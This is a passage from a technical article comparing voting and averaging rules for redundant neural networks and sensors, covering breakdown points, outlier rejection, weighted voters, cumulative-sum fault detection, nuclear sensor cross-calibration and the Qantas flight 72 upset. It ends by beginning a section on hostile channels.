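The median adds less variance relative to the mean when errors are correlated, because every rule in this comparison leaves the shared part of the error unchanged and the rules differ only in how they reduce the independent part. At a correlation of 0.9, the median of three has a variance of 0.945σ² and the mean 0.933σ², a difference of about 1%. For networks that mostly make the same errors, the median therefore protects against a single fault with almost no added variance.

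### How many bad channels each rule survives

The *breakdown point* of a rule is the smallest share of its inputs that can drive the result arbitrarily far from the truth. The statistician Frank Hampel proposed the general idea. Davies and Gather credit the simpler finite-sample version to Donoho (1982) and Donoho and Huber (1983).

| Rule | 3 channels | 5 channels | Very many channels |
|---|---|---|---|
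| Mean | 1 of 3 | 1 of 5 | close to 0% |
| Trimmed mean, one output dropped at each end | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 | close to 0% |
| Median | 2 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 50% |

A trimmed mean that drops the k highest and k lowest outputs breaks down when k + 1 bad outputs fall at the same end. To tolerate the same proportion of bad outputs as channels are added, the designer has to drop a fixed share of the outputs instead of a fixed number.

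The breakdown point measures how many bad channels an averaging method can tolerate, not how far off the result is before breakdown. It also guarantees nothing about accuracy once too many channels are wrong. If the correct steering angle is 10 degrees and two faulty networks output 13 while a healthy one outputs 11, the median is 3 degrees off, which is worse than the mean's 2.33. The median of the A321's three angle-of-attack readings would likewise have come from a frozen sensor.

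### Rejecting outliers before taking the mean

Hampel's *The Breakdown Points of the Mean Combined with Some Rejection Rules* (1985) treats rejecting outliers and then averaging the remaining values as a single procedure. This matters because a rejection test that looks strict can still fail to protect the mean from outliers.

A rule that rejects any output more than three standard deviations from the mean cannot reject anything from a set of ten or fewer outputs, however wrong one of them is, if the mean and standard deviation are calculated from that same set. A bad output shifts the mean and also inflates the standard deviation. With n outputs, none can be more than (n − 1)/√n standard deviations from their mean. This maximum is 1.15 for three outputs and 2.85 for ten.

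Larger sets have a different problem. Suppose that n − m networks give the same output and m faulty ones all output a value that is L higher. The distance of each faulty output from the mean, in standard deviations, is

√[(n − m)(n − 1)/(nm)]

If one of twenty networks outputs 30 degrees and the others output 10, the output of 30 is 4.25 standard deviations from the mean, and the rule rejects it. If two networks output 30, each output is only 2.92 standard deviations from the mean, and the rule keeps both. It would keep them even if they were 300 degrees, because they would still be 2.92 standard deviations from the mean. Repeating the test doesn't help, because the first round removes nothing.

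Statisticians call this the *masking effect*. It differs from masking a fault, because the outliers hide one another but still corrupt the result. As the number of channels grows, the formula approaches √[(1 − f)/f], where f is the share of faulty channels. This equals 3 when f is 10%, so faults in roughly a tenth of the channels are enough to defeat this rule, while the median can tolerate faults in almost half.

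A rule for rejecting outliers protects the mean better if a few outliers can't inflate its measure of spread. One such measure is the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the outputs from their own median. For 10.3, 9.9 and 15.0, those distances are 0, 0.4 and 4.7, so the median absolute deviation is 0.4. Multiplying by 1.48 makes it comparable with a standard deviation and gives 0.59. The output of 15.0 is about eight times that distance from the median, so a limit of three times rejects it.

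The median absolute deviation is unreliable with only three channels, because two of them may happen to be very close. For healthy outputs of 10.0, 10.1 and 10.6 degrees, it is 0.1 degrees. The output of 10.6 is then more than three scaled deviations from the median, so the rule would reject it, although it is only 0.6 degrees above the lowest output.

A redundant system can avoid this by using a fixed tolerance derived from δ, which the current outputs cannot widen. If the system averages only the outputs within 2 degrees of the median, it rejects 15.0 from the first set and keeps all three outputs of the second. The 3δ limit from the earlier median test then also applies to the mean of the accepted outputs, as long as fewer than half of the channels are faulty.

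Rejecting outliers gives full weight to outputs within a limit and no weight to those beyond it. *Robust Statistics* (1989), by a committee of the Royal Society of Chemistry, describes the alternative of keeping outlying observations but giving them less weight.

### Weights from past accuracy, and the 2018 steering experiment

If channels are unbiased and their errors are independent, the most accurate weighted mean gives each channel a weight of 1/σᵢ², where σᵢ is the standard deviation of its error. For the earlier networks with standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 2 degrees, this weighted mean has a variance of 0.12, compared with 0.5 for the plain mean.

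In their steering experiment, Wu and colleagues weighted each network by 1/εᵢ, where εᵢ is the network's root-mean-square error on earlier training data. In the same example, such weights give a variance of 0.15. They are slightly less accurate than the ideal weights but rely less on any single network's record.

The three networks from Udacity's competition had different structures. Chauffeur combined one convolutional network, which analyses the image, with a recurrent network, which takes earlier frames into account. Autumn had five convolutional networks and a recurrent one, and Rambo merged the outputs of three convolutional networks. Wu and colleagues increased each simulated disturbance of the images until the structural similarity index, a measure of how closely an altered image resembles the original, fell to 0.6.

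Wu and colleagues also tested the weighted mean without the voter's step of excluding a single outlier, and it did substantially worse in simulated snow. A fixed weight doesn't change when a network fails in new conditions, as Chauffeur did in snow. The 40% lower error reported earlier is for the complete voter.

The snow test supports excluding large outliers, but the experiment leaves much of the design untested:

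- It introduced no small constant offset into a single network, so it does not show how often a fault inside the tolerance enters the mean.
- It does not compare the weighted mean with a median or a plain mean of the agreeing outputs.
- It does not count false alarms or double errors, so the cost in lost outputs is unknown.
- All three networks received the same altered image, and the recorded drive could not respond to their steering.

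Wu and colleagues left the cost of extra networks, and the effects of different structures, training datasets and failure rates, to future work. A fault inside the tolerance would be most harmful in the network with the best record, because that network gets the most weight. In the example with outputs of 10.3, 9.9 and 11.8, giving the faulty network half the total weight raises the combined output from 10.67 to 10.95 degrees without triggering an alarm.

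### Weights from current agreement

A voter can instead calculate new weights at every reading. Latif-Shabgahi, Hirst and Bennett, in *A Novel Family of Weighted Average Voters for Fault-Tolerant Computer Control Systems*, describe several ways to do this for conventional control systems. In an older formula by Lorczak, an output's weight is

wᵢ = 1/(1 + the product of dᵢⱼ²/β² over all other outputs j)

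where dᵢⱼ is the distance between outputs i and j, and β is a scale the designer chooses. One exact match makes the product zero, so an output with an identical partner gets full weight however far it is from everything else.

Latif-Shabgahi, Hirst and Bennett replace the product with an average. They first score the agreement of each pair:

sᵢⱼ = 1/(1 + (dᵢⱼ/a)^q)

Two outputs score 1 if they are identical and ½ if they differ by *a*. The exponent *q* sets how steeply the score falls as the difference grows. Each output's weight is its average score with the others. As *q* increases, the voter behaves more like one with a hard tolerance of *a*.

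The earlier table used a = 2 degrees and q = 2. For outputs of 11, 11 and 13 degrees, the two healthy networks have a score of 1 with each other and ½ with the faulty one. Each healthy network has a weight of 0.75 and the faulty one has a weight of 0.5, so the weighted mean is 11.5 degrees.

The exponent q determines how far a large fault can move the output. If two healthy networks agree exactly and a third is off by d, the output moves by d/(3 + (d/a)^q). With a = 2 and q = 2, the shift peaks at 0.58 degrees when d is about 3.5 degrees, then shrinks for larger faults. With the same a and q = 1, the shift keeps growing towards 2 degrees, reaching 1.96 for a fault of 300 degrees. The q = 2 version also avoids the sudden jump in output that a hard tolerance causes when it excludes a drifting channel.

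In the simulation, the correct value followed a wave between 0 and 80, and three modules had random errors. A result counted as correct if it was within 0.5 of the correct value. Over 10,000 cycles with small lasting errors, the new voters gave 1% to 12% more correct outputs than Lorczak's. With brief errors, the best version, q = 1, was at most 1% better.

Latif-Shabgahi and colleagues report only the share of correct outputs. If a voter always answers, the rest of its outputs are wrong, so the share of wrong outputs is also known. They don't report how large the errors were, and q = 1 is weakest on error size.

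The same study describes weighting each module by how often it has agreed with the others. In an earlier experiment, this approach gave more correct and fewer incorrect outputs than Lorczak's formula. This record of agreement changes slowly, so a module that has just failed may keep a high weight for a while.

### Voters that refuse and voters that always answer

Latif-Shabgahi and colleagues divide voters into two types. Type A voters produce an output only when enough inputs agree. They include majority voters, which require more than half of the inputs to agree, and plurality voters, which accept the largest agreeing group. Type B voters, which include the median and weighted means, always produce an output.

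The next table shows the difference when at least two of three networks are faulty or very inaccurate. The correct angle is 10 degrees, the tolerance is 2 degrees, and the majority voter outputs the mean of an agreeing pair.

| Outputs | Majority voter | Median voter |
|---|---|---|
| 7, 10, 13 | withheld | 10, correct |
| 10, 13, 16 | withheld | 13, wrong |
| 10, 13, 13.5 | 13.25, wrong | 13, wrong |

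Because a median voter always gives an answer, it can be both right and wrong more often than a voter that sometimes gives none. Bass, Latif-Shabgahi and Bennett (1997) compared seven voters on three simulated modules with multiple errors. The median voter produced the most correct outputs but also the most catastrophic ones, meaning wrong outputs that the system passes on as valid. Majority and plurality voters produced the fewest catastrophic outputs, and a three-domain voter fell between them and the median.

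These comparisons concentrate on multiple errors because, according to the 2005 study of dynamic tolerances by Latif-Shabgahi and colleagues, the common voters are indistinguishable when only one module is faulty. That is reasonable if a test only counts outputs as correct or incorrect within a tolerance. But such a count can miss the difference between the mean (about 11.67) and the median (11) of 11, 11 and 13, which may matter to a controller.

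When the current outputs disagree, a voter can also use past outputs to choose between them. If the last output was 10.1 degrees and the networks now output 10, 13 and 16, 10 is the most plausible choice. Latif-Shabgahi, Bennett and Bass (2002), in *Voting Algorithms in Multiple Error Scenarios for Real-Time Control Applications*, call these predictor voters. In their tests with three simultaneous errors, predictor voters were safer than the median but less safe than majority voting. The paper recommends predictor voters for systems that can tolerate some incorrect outputs in order to keep working for a long time.

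All of these experiments added random numbers to a known correct value. A neural network's errors depend on the scene, and other networks often make the same ones, so the rankings may not carry over to learned models.

### Traffic signs: weights and the choice of a fallback

Gao and colleagues compared voting rules on three trained image classifiers, AlexNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0. They used half of a set of 12,630 traffic-sign images to set the weights and the other half to test the rules. Each network's weight was inversely proportional to a risk score in which a severe mistake, such as confusing speed limits of 30 and 80, counted ten times as much as a minor one. The weights were 0.573 for EfficientNetB0, 0.301 for VGG16 and 0.126 for AlexNet.

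| Rule | Accuracy | Severe mistakes | Minor mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetB0 alone | 98.13% | 17 | 27 |
| Majority vote | 97.88% | 17 | 56 |
| Soft voting, equal weights | 98.32% | 14 | 47 |
| Soft voting, risk-based weights | 98.40% | 11 | 24 |

Weighted soft voting did best on all three measures, but the differences were small. When Gao and colleagues divided the images again, weighted voting made 14 severe mistakes, compared with 15 for equal weights, and its accuracy was 0.01 percentage points higher.

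Applying the same weights to the networks' labels instead of their probabilities is much less useful. EfficientNetB0 has more than half of the total weight, so the weighted vote always gives the same label as EfficientNetB0 alone. On the second division of the images, the two methods had identical results on every measure.

Gao and colleagues also used a language model to generate weights of 0.419, 0.375 and 0.206. Any two networks together outweighed the third, so this weighted vote differed from a majority vote only when all three disagreed. In those cases the weighted vote used EfficientNetB0's prediction, while the majority vote in the experiment used the prediction of AlexNet, the weakest network. Using EfficientNetB0 instead of AlexNet in these cases raised accuracy from 97.88% to 98.24%.

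The fallback had a much larger effect on images altered to mislead the networks. In one such test, the majority vote made 338 severe mistakes and the vote with the language model's weights made 63, although their accuracy was nearly the same. If the weights were similar to those in the first test, almost all of the difference came from the fallback used when no two networks agreed. If the car could manage without an answer in those cases, withholding it would have avoided the mistakes of both fallbacks.

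### Rail tracks: voting on pixels or trusting one network

*Using N-Version Architectures for Railway Segmentation with Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares combining network outputs with selecting among them. Three networks estimated the probability that each pixel of a camera image showed the track ahead of a train. Researchers at HTW Berlin tested two rules on 2,328 images.

Pixel majority voting labels a pixel as track if at least two of the three networks give it a probability above 0.46. This is the same as checking whether the median probability is above 0.46. The mean can give a different label, because one very confident network can raise it above the threshold. For probabilities of 0.40, 0.40 and 0.95, the median is 0.40, so the pixel is background, but the mean is 0.58, which would make it track. The experiment did not include the mean.

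The other rule, maximum confidence voting, passes on the complete output of whichever network is most confident. It picked the best of the three outputs for 56.9% of the images and the worst for just over 10%. In one tunnel image, it picked the output of a network that had found no track but had a confidence of 1.0.

A pixel vote can beat the best network, which choosing one network's output cannot do, because the networks may be wrong about different pixels. The vote beat the best network on 32% of images and the middle-ranked network on almost 85%. It did worse than the worst network on only 13 images, and by at most 0.01 in intersection over union.

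The system also multiplies its confidence by the average overlap between the three pairs of outputs, and it can slow or stop the train if the result is below 0.56. If one network finds no track, two of the three overlaps are zero, so the average of all three is at most one third. The train then slows even if the other two networks agree perfectly. The vote masks the fault in the image, but the low confidence still indicates that something is wrong. Slowing the train in response reduces availability.

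Raising the confidence threshold only slightly improved the average quality of the accepted images. The researchers chose both thresholds using the test images, which were mostly simple scenes, so the results may be optimistic. Neither the traffic-sign study nor the rail study compares a mean with a median on a continuous output such as a steering angle.

### Choosing a rule

| Rule | Does it mask a fault? | Does it reveal a fault? | When it is the better choice |
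|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | Only dilutes it | No | Errors are mostly random and any faults are small |
| Mean of the consistent set | Yes, if the fault exceeds the tolerance | Yes, if the fault exceeds the tolerance | Faults are usually large and δ is well known |
| Median | Limits a fault of any size in a minority of channels | Not by itself | The controller always needs a value and δ is uncertain |
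| Trimmed mean | Limits up to k faults | Not by itself | There are five or more channels |
| Weights by past accuracy | No, and it may amplify one | No | Channels differ in accuracy and conditions match the record |
| Weights by current agreement | Largely, if q is 2 or more | A low weight is a warning | Sudden jumps would disturb the controller |
| Selection of one channel | Only if a check excludes the faulty channel | Only through that check | A value between two outputs would be unsafe |
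| Refusal | Keeps a detected fault out of the output | Yes, but not always which channel | The system has a safe state or can wait |

Selecting one channel's output and taking the median of three channels both return an output that one of the networks produced. If two networks would steer left around an obstacle and the third would steer right, the median is one of the two left-hand outputs, while the mean may steer toward the obstacle.

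A system can use one rule for control and another for fault detection. Benítez Pérez, Ortega Arjona and Latif Shabgahi (2007), writing about conventional sensors, describe fault detection as a way to identify drifts while they develop and voting as a way to mask the resulting errors. A car could steer by the median and separately record how far each network is from it. If the outputs are 10.3, 9.9 and 11.8 degrees, steering by the median keeps the error to 0.3 degrees, and the car records that the third network is 1.5 degrees above the median. A single difference of that size is within the tolerance, so it raises no alarm.

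## Finding the faulty channel by watching each one over time

A single reading 1.5 degrees above the median is weak evidence of a fault, because a healthy network can be that far off in a difficult scene. If the same network is 1.5 degrees high in most readings for an hour, a fault is much more likely. The fault is easier to see in the residuals than in the output, where averaging has diluted it.

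### Counting bad readings

The simplest test over time is a persistence counter. It goes up by one for each reading outside the tolerance, resets to zero at the first reading inside it, and signals a fault when it reaches a set number, such as 20 in Davis's midvalue voter.

A counter allows a tighter tolerance. In the earlier table of false alarms, two healthy networks differed by more than a 1-degree tolerance in 15.7% of comparisons. If successive readings are independent, the chance that ten given comparisons all exceed it is 0.157¹⁰, or about 1 in 100 million. The pair then causes a false alarm about once in 1,800 hours. A network with an offset of 2.5 degrees exceeds the tolerance in 98.3% of comparisons, so the counter reaches ten after 11 readings on average, or about half a second.

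Small faults take much longer to detect. An offset of 0.92 degrees exceeds the tolerance in only 46% of comparisons, so ten in a row take almost four minutes to occur on average. The counter never detects an intermittent fault if every tenth reading is good, however wrong the others are, because each good reading resets the count before it reaches ten.

### Adding up small differences

A cumulative-sum test also uses the readings inside the tolerance. It first divides each residual by its normal standard deviation, which gives a value y. As *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* defines it, the sum after each reading is

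S = max(0, previous S + y − k)

The *allowance* k pulls the sum back towards zero while the channel is healthy, and the test raises an alarm when S exceeds a level h. A second sum uses −y to detect a channel that reads too low.

Suppose three steering networks have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees. The difference between one network and the mean of the other two then has a standard deviation of 0.61 degrees, so an offset of 0.92 degrees is a shift of 1.5 standard deviations. The table shows six readings with k = 0.5 and h = 5.

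| Reading | Residual | y | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73° | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 1.29° | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 0.24° | 0.4 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 1.16° | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 1.10° | 1.8 | 4.9 |
| 6 | 0.98° | 1.6 | 6.0 |

None of these residuals would trigger an alarm set at three standard deviations, which is 1.84 degrees. But each reading adds 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 to the sum on average, so the sum reaches 5 after about five readings. A more exact calculation, which allows for random variation and for the sum overshooting 5, gives 5.7 readings. The three-standard-deviation test would need about 15.

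The allowance is usually half the shift that the designer wants to detect. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, traces this choice to the sequential probability ratio test, which adds up how strongly each reading favours one explanation over another. If healthy residuals are normal with a mean of 0 and a fault shifts the mean to d, both in standard deviations, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is

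d(y − d/2)

A reading is therefore evidence for the fault if it is above d/2 and against it if it is below. An allowance of 0.5 suits a shift of 1. For a shift of 1.5, 0.75 is best, but 0.5 is more sensitive to smaller faults.

An alarm level of 5 is too low for a car. The software vendor SigmaXL calculates that, with k = 0.5 and h = 5, a healthy process triggers a false alarm every 465 samples on average, which at 20 readings per second is one every 23 seconds for each network. Raising h helps because the time between false alarms grows roughly exponentially with h, while the detection time grows only in proportion to it. By a standard approximation, raising h to 14.6 reduces false alarms to one per 100 hours while still detecting the 0.92-degree offset in about 15 readings, or less than a second.

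The next table compares three tests on the difference between one pair of networks. The cumulative-sum test's alarm level of 17.5 gives it the same false-alarm rate as the counter.

| Test | Time between false alarms | Readings to detect 2.5° | Readings to detect 0.92° |
|---|---|---|---|
| One comparison beyond 1° | 0.3 seconds | 1 | 2 |
| Ten in a row beyond 1° | 1,800 hours | 11 | 4,600 |
| Cumulative sum | 1,800 hours | 6 | 23 |

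The cumulative sum is much better for the small fault. With only one pair, though, neither test shows which network is faulty.

### When a healthy network's error depends on the road

All these figures assume that successive readings are independent, but a network's errors usually persist from one reading to the next. Suppose the difference between two healthy networks stays the same for a second at a time, because the scene hardly changes, and then takes a new random value. Ten bad readings in a row are then no stronger evidence of a fault than one. The counter that would cause one false alarm in 1,800 hours if readings were independent now causes about 480 an hour.

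A cumulative sum has the same weakness. If a healthy network steers 0.6 degrees wide in long left-hand bends, its residual shifts by about one standard deviation there. In a five-second bend, the sum rises by 0.5 per reading to about 50, which triggers an alarm at any of the levels above, even though the network has not changed since the designer approved it.

The designer can subtract the residual that is normal for that kind of bend before adding the remainder to the sum. This requires enough healthy data from each condition. The correction also has to stay fixed while the test runs, because if it kept adapting, it would gradually subtract the effect of the fault too.

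Another option is to add only one value per drive. If a network's average residual normally varies by 0.1 degrees from one drive to the next, a lasting shift of 0.3 degrees is three standard deviations, and a test with k = 0.5 and h = 5 detects it after two or three drives. That is too slow to protect the car from a sudden failure, but fast enough to send a loose camera for repair. The drives have to be comparable, because otherwise a change in conditions, such as a week of mountain driving, will look like a fault.

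Trained networks, unlike sensors, can also be tested on stored inputs. While the car is parked, it can run a network on stored images and compare the results with the original outputs. If the hardware always gives the same result for the same image, as in Doran and Reif's test, even a tiny difference points to a damaged weight or circuit. This test cannot find a dirty lens, because the stored images bypass the camera.

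Two 2025 designs described earlier respond to disagreement between learned models at run time. The rail system from HTW Berlin slows the train, and Wen and colleagues' voter skips a decision, but both react only to the current outputs. The same comparisons could also be tracked and tested over time. If one rail network's overlap with the others normally averages 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and its average falls to 0.85, a cumulative sum with k = 0.5 and h = 5 would detect the change after about ten independent images.

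Wen and colleagues also use rejuvenation, which restarts or reloads a model to clear faults that may have built up. This can remove a corrupted weight that no comparison has detected, but it can't correct a training mistake, which the reloaded model would still contain.

### Cross-calibration in nuclear plants

Nuclear plants have long looked for slow faults among redundant sensors. Technicians traditionally recalibrate safety-related sensors once per fuel cycle, but *Redundant Sensor Calibration and Estimation for Monitoring and Control* (Jin, Ray and Edwards) cites studies in which less than 5% of the manually calibrated instruments needed any correction. In cross-calibration, software averages the redundant sensors' readings during operation and compares each sensor with that average. Technicians then need to recalibrate only the sensors that have drifted.

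The average is here the reference for finding the fault, so a drifting sensor can distort the test that should detect it. Kassim and Heo (2017), in *A Modified Parity Space Averaging Technique for Online Calibration of Redundant Sensors*, describe four ways to calculate it:

- Straight averaging gives every sensor the same weight.
- Band averaging first removes readings outside a band.
- Weighted averaging gives less weight to sensors that are far from the others.
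- Parity-space averaging draws an error band around each reading and gives more weight to sensors whose bands overlap with others.

The table applies these methods to the earlier steering outputs, in which the third network is faulty and the correct angle is 10 degrees. The band extends 2 degrees on either side of the median, and the weighted average uses Kassim and Heo's distance formula.

| Reference | 10.3, 9.9, 15.0 | 10.3, 9.9, 11.8 |
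|---|---|---|
| Straight average | 11.73° | 10.67° |
| Band average | 10.10° | 10.67° |
| Distance-weighted average | 11.54° | 10.61° |
| Parity space, isolated sensor counts as 1 | 11.08° | 10.67° |
| Parity space, isolated sensor counts as 0 | 10.10° | 10.67° |

The last two rows differ in how they count overlaps. Kassim and Heo give a sensor with no overlapping neighbour a weight of 1, so it still affects the result. *Inferential Modeling and Independent Component Analysis for Redundant Sensor Validation* (Ding, 2004) describes a version that counts only the other sensors that agree, so an isolated sensor gets a weight of 0. When the fault is within the tolerance, both versions reduce to the straight average.

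The distance formula barely improves on the straight average. With three sensors, a single outlier always keeps at least 29% of the weight, so a large enough fault can move the reference any distance. Kassim and Heo mentioned a separate fault-isolation test that can set the weight to zero, but did not use it in this study.

Ding calls the effect of a faulty sensor on the reference *spillover*. With two sensors, spillover makes the healthy one look as bad as the faulty one, and even with more sensors it can lead to a wrong diagnosis. Ding used three of nine redundant channels from a nuclear plant, and one of the three had drifted. The Instrument Calibration and Monitoring Program (ICMP), a parity-space method from the US Electric Power Research Institute, identified the drifting channel but also flagged a healthy one, because the method's reference had drifted too.

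Ding instead used independent component analysis. This method treats the readings as mixtures of unrelated signals, such as the true pressure, a drift and electrical noise, and calculates weights that separate them. It flagged only the drifting channel, and it also identified that channel when Ding kept just one healthy channel alongside it.

The amount of past data strongly affected the weights in the two-channel test. When Ding kept all the readings from the start and added new ones, the drifting channel's weight fell from 0.46 after 100 readings to −0.09 after 400, then stayed close to zero. With a moving window of the latest 100 readings, its weight was 0.84 at one point, later fell to 0.14, and then rose again to 0.47. The short window would therefore have given more weight again to a sensor that was still faulty.

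The method needs signals with stable statistical behaviour, which are common in a plant at constant power but not in a car in traffic. Ding therefore checked whether the weights added up to about 1, and went back to the simple average if they did not. The method also favours the channels that vary least, but a sluggish sensor may vary little without being accurate.

Jin and colleagues gradually reduce a drifting sensor's weight in the average. They simulated 2.5 hours of temperature measurements in a reactor with four pairs of sensors, and made one sensor drift by 10°F per hour for 48 minutes. By the end it was 8°F off, which would have moved an unweighted average of four readings by 2°F. Their filter reduced the sensor's weight to zero, kept the estimate close to the healthy sensors, and restored the weight after the fault ended. The gradual change also avoids the jump that occurs when a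 voter suddenly drops a channel. However, they tested only one simulated fault, a steady drift that suited the method.

Their filter also corrects each sensor for its estimated error. A corrected sensor can agree with the others while its hardware is getting worse, so the maintenance record has to include the size of the correction.

Kassim and Heo compared reference methods on four hydrogen-pressure sensors at a research reactor. They counted how many of each sensor's readings were within three standard deviations of the reference. The next table gives the results for ICMP and for their best variant, which combines distance, overlapping bands and whether the signals move in the same direction.

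| Condition | Reference | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Sensor 3 | Sensor 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | ICMP | 37% | 0% | 11% | 15% |
| Normal operation | Best variant | 83% | 0% | 11% | 13% |
| Shutdown | ICMP | 45% | 0% | 33% | 39% |
| Shutdown | Best variant | 75% | 0% | 70% | 78% |

Both methods put every reading from sensor 2 outside the band, which Kassim and Heo attribute to a shifted zero point. They also count the higher percentages for the other sensors as an improvement. The improvement is less certain, because the true pressure was unknown and the width of the band depends on how much the reference varies. ICMP's reference varied less, which made its band narrower. Long stretches of data from sensors 3 and 4 were also missing. The comparison is stronger evidence that sensor 2 deviated from the others than that one reference was more accurate.

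### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth suddenly pitched nose down at 37,000 feet. One of its three air data units was sending brief false values, or spikes, for the angle of attack and other measurements. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB)'s final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), explains how these spikes got through the system even though the other two units were healthy.

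The flight computers checked all three angle-of-attack values against their median 25 times a second. If one value deviated too far for more than a second, the computers rejected that unit's air data for the rest of the flight. As long as all three values were consistent, the computers used the average of units 1 and 2. The A330 used the median for most other measurements, but not for angle of attack, because sensors 2 and 3 were close together on the right side of the aircraft. If the aircraft flew slightly sideways, both could be wrong by a similar amount, and the median would then come from one of them instead of from sensor 1 on the left.

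The computers also limited how fast the average could change. If unit 1 or 2 deviated too far from the median, the computers kept using the last good value for 1.2 seconds. They then accepted the next average without comparing the three values or limiting the change. The table shows the first pitch-down as Airbus reconstructed it in simulations.

| Time after the first spike began | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Value the computers used |
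|---|---|---|---|
| Just before | about 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° |
| 0 to 1.2 seconds | a spike shorter than 1 second | 2.3° | 2.3°, from memory |
| 1.2 to about 1.6 seconds | a second spike, 50.6° | 2.3° | about 26° |
| After the second spike | normal | 2.3° | falling gradually from 26° |

Each spike was too short to trigger the one-second rejection. The second spike happened to be present when the 1.2 seconds ended, so the computers averaged 50.6 and 2.3 degrees to get about 26. They responded as if the aircraft were about to stall and moved the elevators, the control surfaces on the tail, by 10 degrees to lower the nose. According to the ATSB, at least 119 of the 315 passengers and crew were injured, 12 seriously. A second, weaker pitch-down followed less than three minutes later.

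A deviation of 48 degrees was easy to detect, and the computers switched to the remembered value because they had detected the first spike. The accident therefore shows a weakness in the monitoring around the average, not a small fault hidden by averaging. Unit 1 had been sending spikes for two minutes, but the rejection test depended only on how long each one lasted. Counting separate spikes could have identified the faulty unit before the first pitch-down.

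Airbus added the 1.2-second hold when it redesigned the algorithm to fix a problem seen in a test flight in December 1991. On that flight, an earlier version had rejected sensor 1, which was correct, because sensors 2 and 3 were temporarily wrong at the same time. In its safety assessment, Airbus then found only one way for false data to cause such a pitch-down, a simultaneous failure of two units. The ATSB thinks engineers could probably have found the weakness by testing every type of input in each mode, especially in the transitions between modes.

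This sequence caused a pitch-down only once in more than 28 million flight hours. In 2006 the same unit had produced false stall warnings for 30 minutes without any reported effect on the flight path. Tests based on typical faults could easily have missed the dangerous timing.

Airbus kept the average of units 1 and 2. The new software removed the 1.2-second hold and added more checks that the three values were consistent, according to ATSB's *Angle or attack processing algorithm*. It also monitors each value over time for oscillation or general inconsistency, and rejects an erratic unit's air data for the rest of the flight.

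### The risk of a second fault

The danger of a latent fault depends on how long it stays undetected. Suppose each of three networks develops a fault at a rate of λ = 0.0001 per hour, independently of the others. If one fault stays latent for T hours, the chance that at least one of the other two networks also fails in that time is

1 − e^(−2λT)

For short periods, this is about 2λT. The three networks together develop first faults at a rate of 3λ, so the approximate rate of double faults is 3λ × 2λT = 6λ²T.

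| Time to find the first fault | Chance of a second fault before then | Double faults per million hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.0003% | 0.001 |
| 10 hours | 0.2% | 0.6 |
| 1,000 hours | 18% | 54 |

If a workshop inspects the networks every 1,000 hours, a fault goes undetected for 500 hours on average, which roughly halves the figures in the last row. A shared cause, such as damp getting into two cameras, raises those figures. After Qantas flight 72, Airbus found less serious weaknesses in how the A330 processed some other measurements. These weaknesses all required one of the three units to be unavailable already.

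A 2005 incident on a Boeing 777 shows that protection can also fail after a fault is known. ATSB's *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, Western Australia* (2007) reports that the crew got a low-airspeed warning while climbing out of Perth on 1 August. According to the US aviation regulator's emergency order, quoted in RVS's *B777, anomalous flight behavior and partial Loss of Control*, the aircraft pitched up, climbed above 41,000 feet and slowed to 158 knots, which set off the stall warning. The crew disconnected the autopilot and regained control.

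*The Dangers of Failure Masking in Fault-Tolerant Software* (Johnson and Holloway, 2007) reports that a software anomaly allowed an aircraft's air data unit to process measurements from an accelerometer already known to be faulty. The autopilot and primary flight computer then used the result. The fault was not strictly latent, since it was known, but the aircraft was still flying with the faulty part installed, and its safety depended on software to keep the part's data out.

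### What guidance asks for, and what to record

Aviation rules require failures with worse consequences to be rarer. The ATSB gives a limit of between one in 10 million and one in a billion flight hours for "hazardous" effects, the category that fits Qantas flight 72. European certification rules for large aircraft also limit the probability of a latent failure to 1 in 1,000 if it can stay latent for more than one flight and could be catastrophic in combination with one other failure. At the fault rate in the table, a single network reaches that probability after 10 hours without a check.

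For the most safety-critical functions in road vehicles, the functional-safety standard ISO 26262 sets a target that latent faults make up no more than 10% of the relevant hardware fault rate. The target covers random hardware faults, so a network that misjudges snow because of its training data can still meet it.

The older aviation standards that the ATSB reviews were written for conventional systems, but two of their requirements also apply well to redundant networks. DO-178B, a standard for aircraft software, calls for developers to determine how incoming data can fail. For a voter, these failures include spikes, oscillation and frozen outputs, in every mode and transition. ARP4754, a guide to developing complex aircraft systems, calls for designers to state their assumptions and justify them with data. For an average of networks, the assumptions include the normal error bound, the independence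 of the errors and how long an error usually persists. Independence is particularly hard to justify because different models often make the same mistakes.

A system can test these assumptions in operation only if it records more than the mean. A useful record contains:

- every channel's output, with the time and an identifier for the input
- the channels in the mean, the tolerance and any weights or corrections
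- each channel's residuals and cumulative sums
- every exclusion, return and use of a remembered value, with the reason
- the version of each model and the driving conditions

Each channel's output should be recorded outside that channel. On Qantas flight 72, the faulty unit's memory contained no fault messages and lacked some routine entries. Investigators also had to infer from simulations that the decisive spike had lasted at least 0.4 seconds, and they could reproduce the second pitch-down only with a sequence of at least four spikes. For a car that averages steering angles 20 times a second, storing every channel's output at that rate would make most of this kind of reconstruction unnecessary.

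## When a channel is hostile, and when training updates are averaged

The tests described so far rely on faults not adapting to them. An accidental fault passes the comparison only while it happens to be small. An adversary who controls a channel, however, may know the tolerance and see the other channels' outputs, and can then choose a value that passes every time.

### Staying inside the tolerance

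In the steering example, the healthy networks output 10.3 and 9.9 degrees and the tolerance is 2. An attacker who controls the third network can output 11.9, which raises the mean from 10.1 to 10.7. When the road bends, the attacker keeps its output the same distance above the healthy ones. The earlier limit of 2δ/n still holds, so with δ = 1 degree the attacker can't move the mean by more than 0.67 degrees.

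Small errors can add up if they always point the same way. Suppose three channels estimate a vehicle's speed, and the system calculates the vehicle's position from their mean. A constant error of 0.6 metres per second in that mean puts the position 2,160 metres off after an hour. If the error had the same size but a random direction each second, the position would typically be off by about 36 metres.

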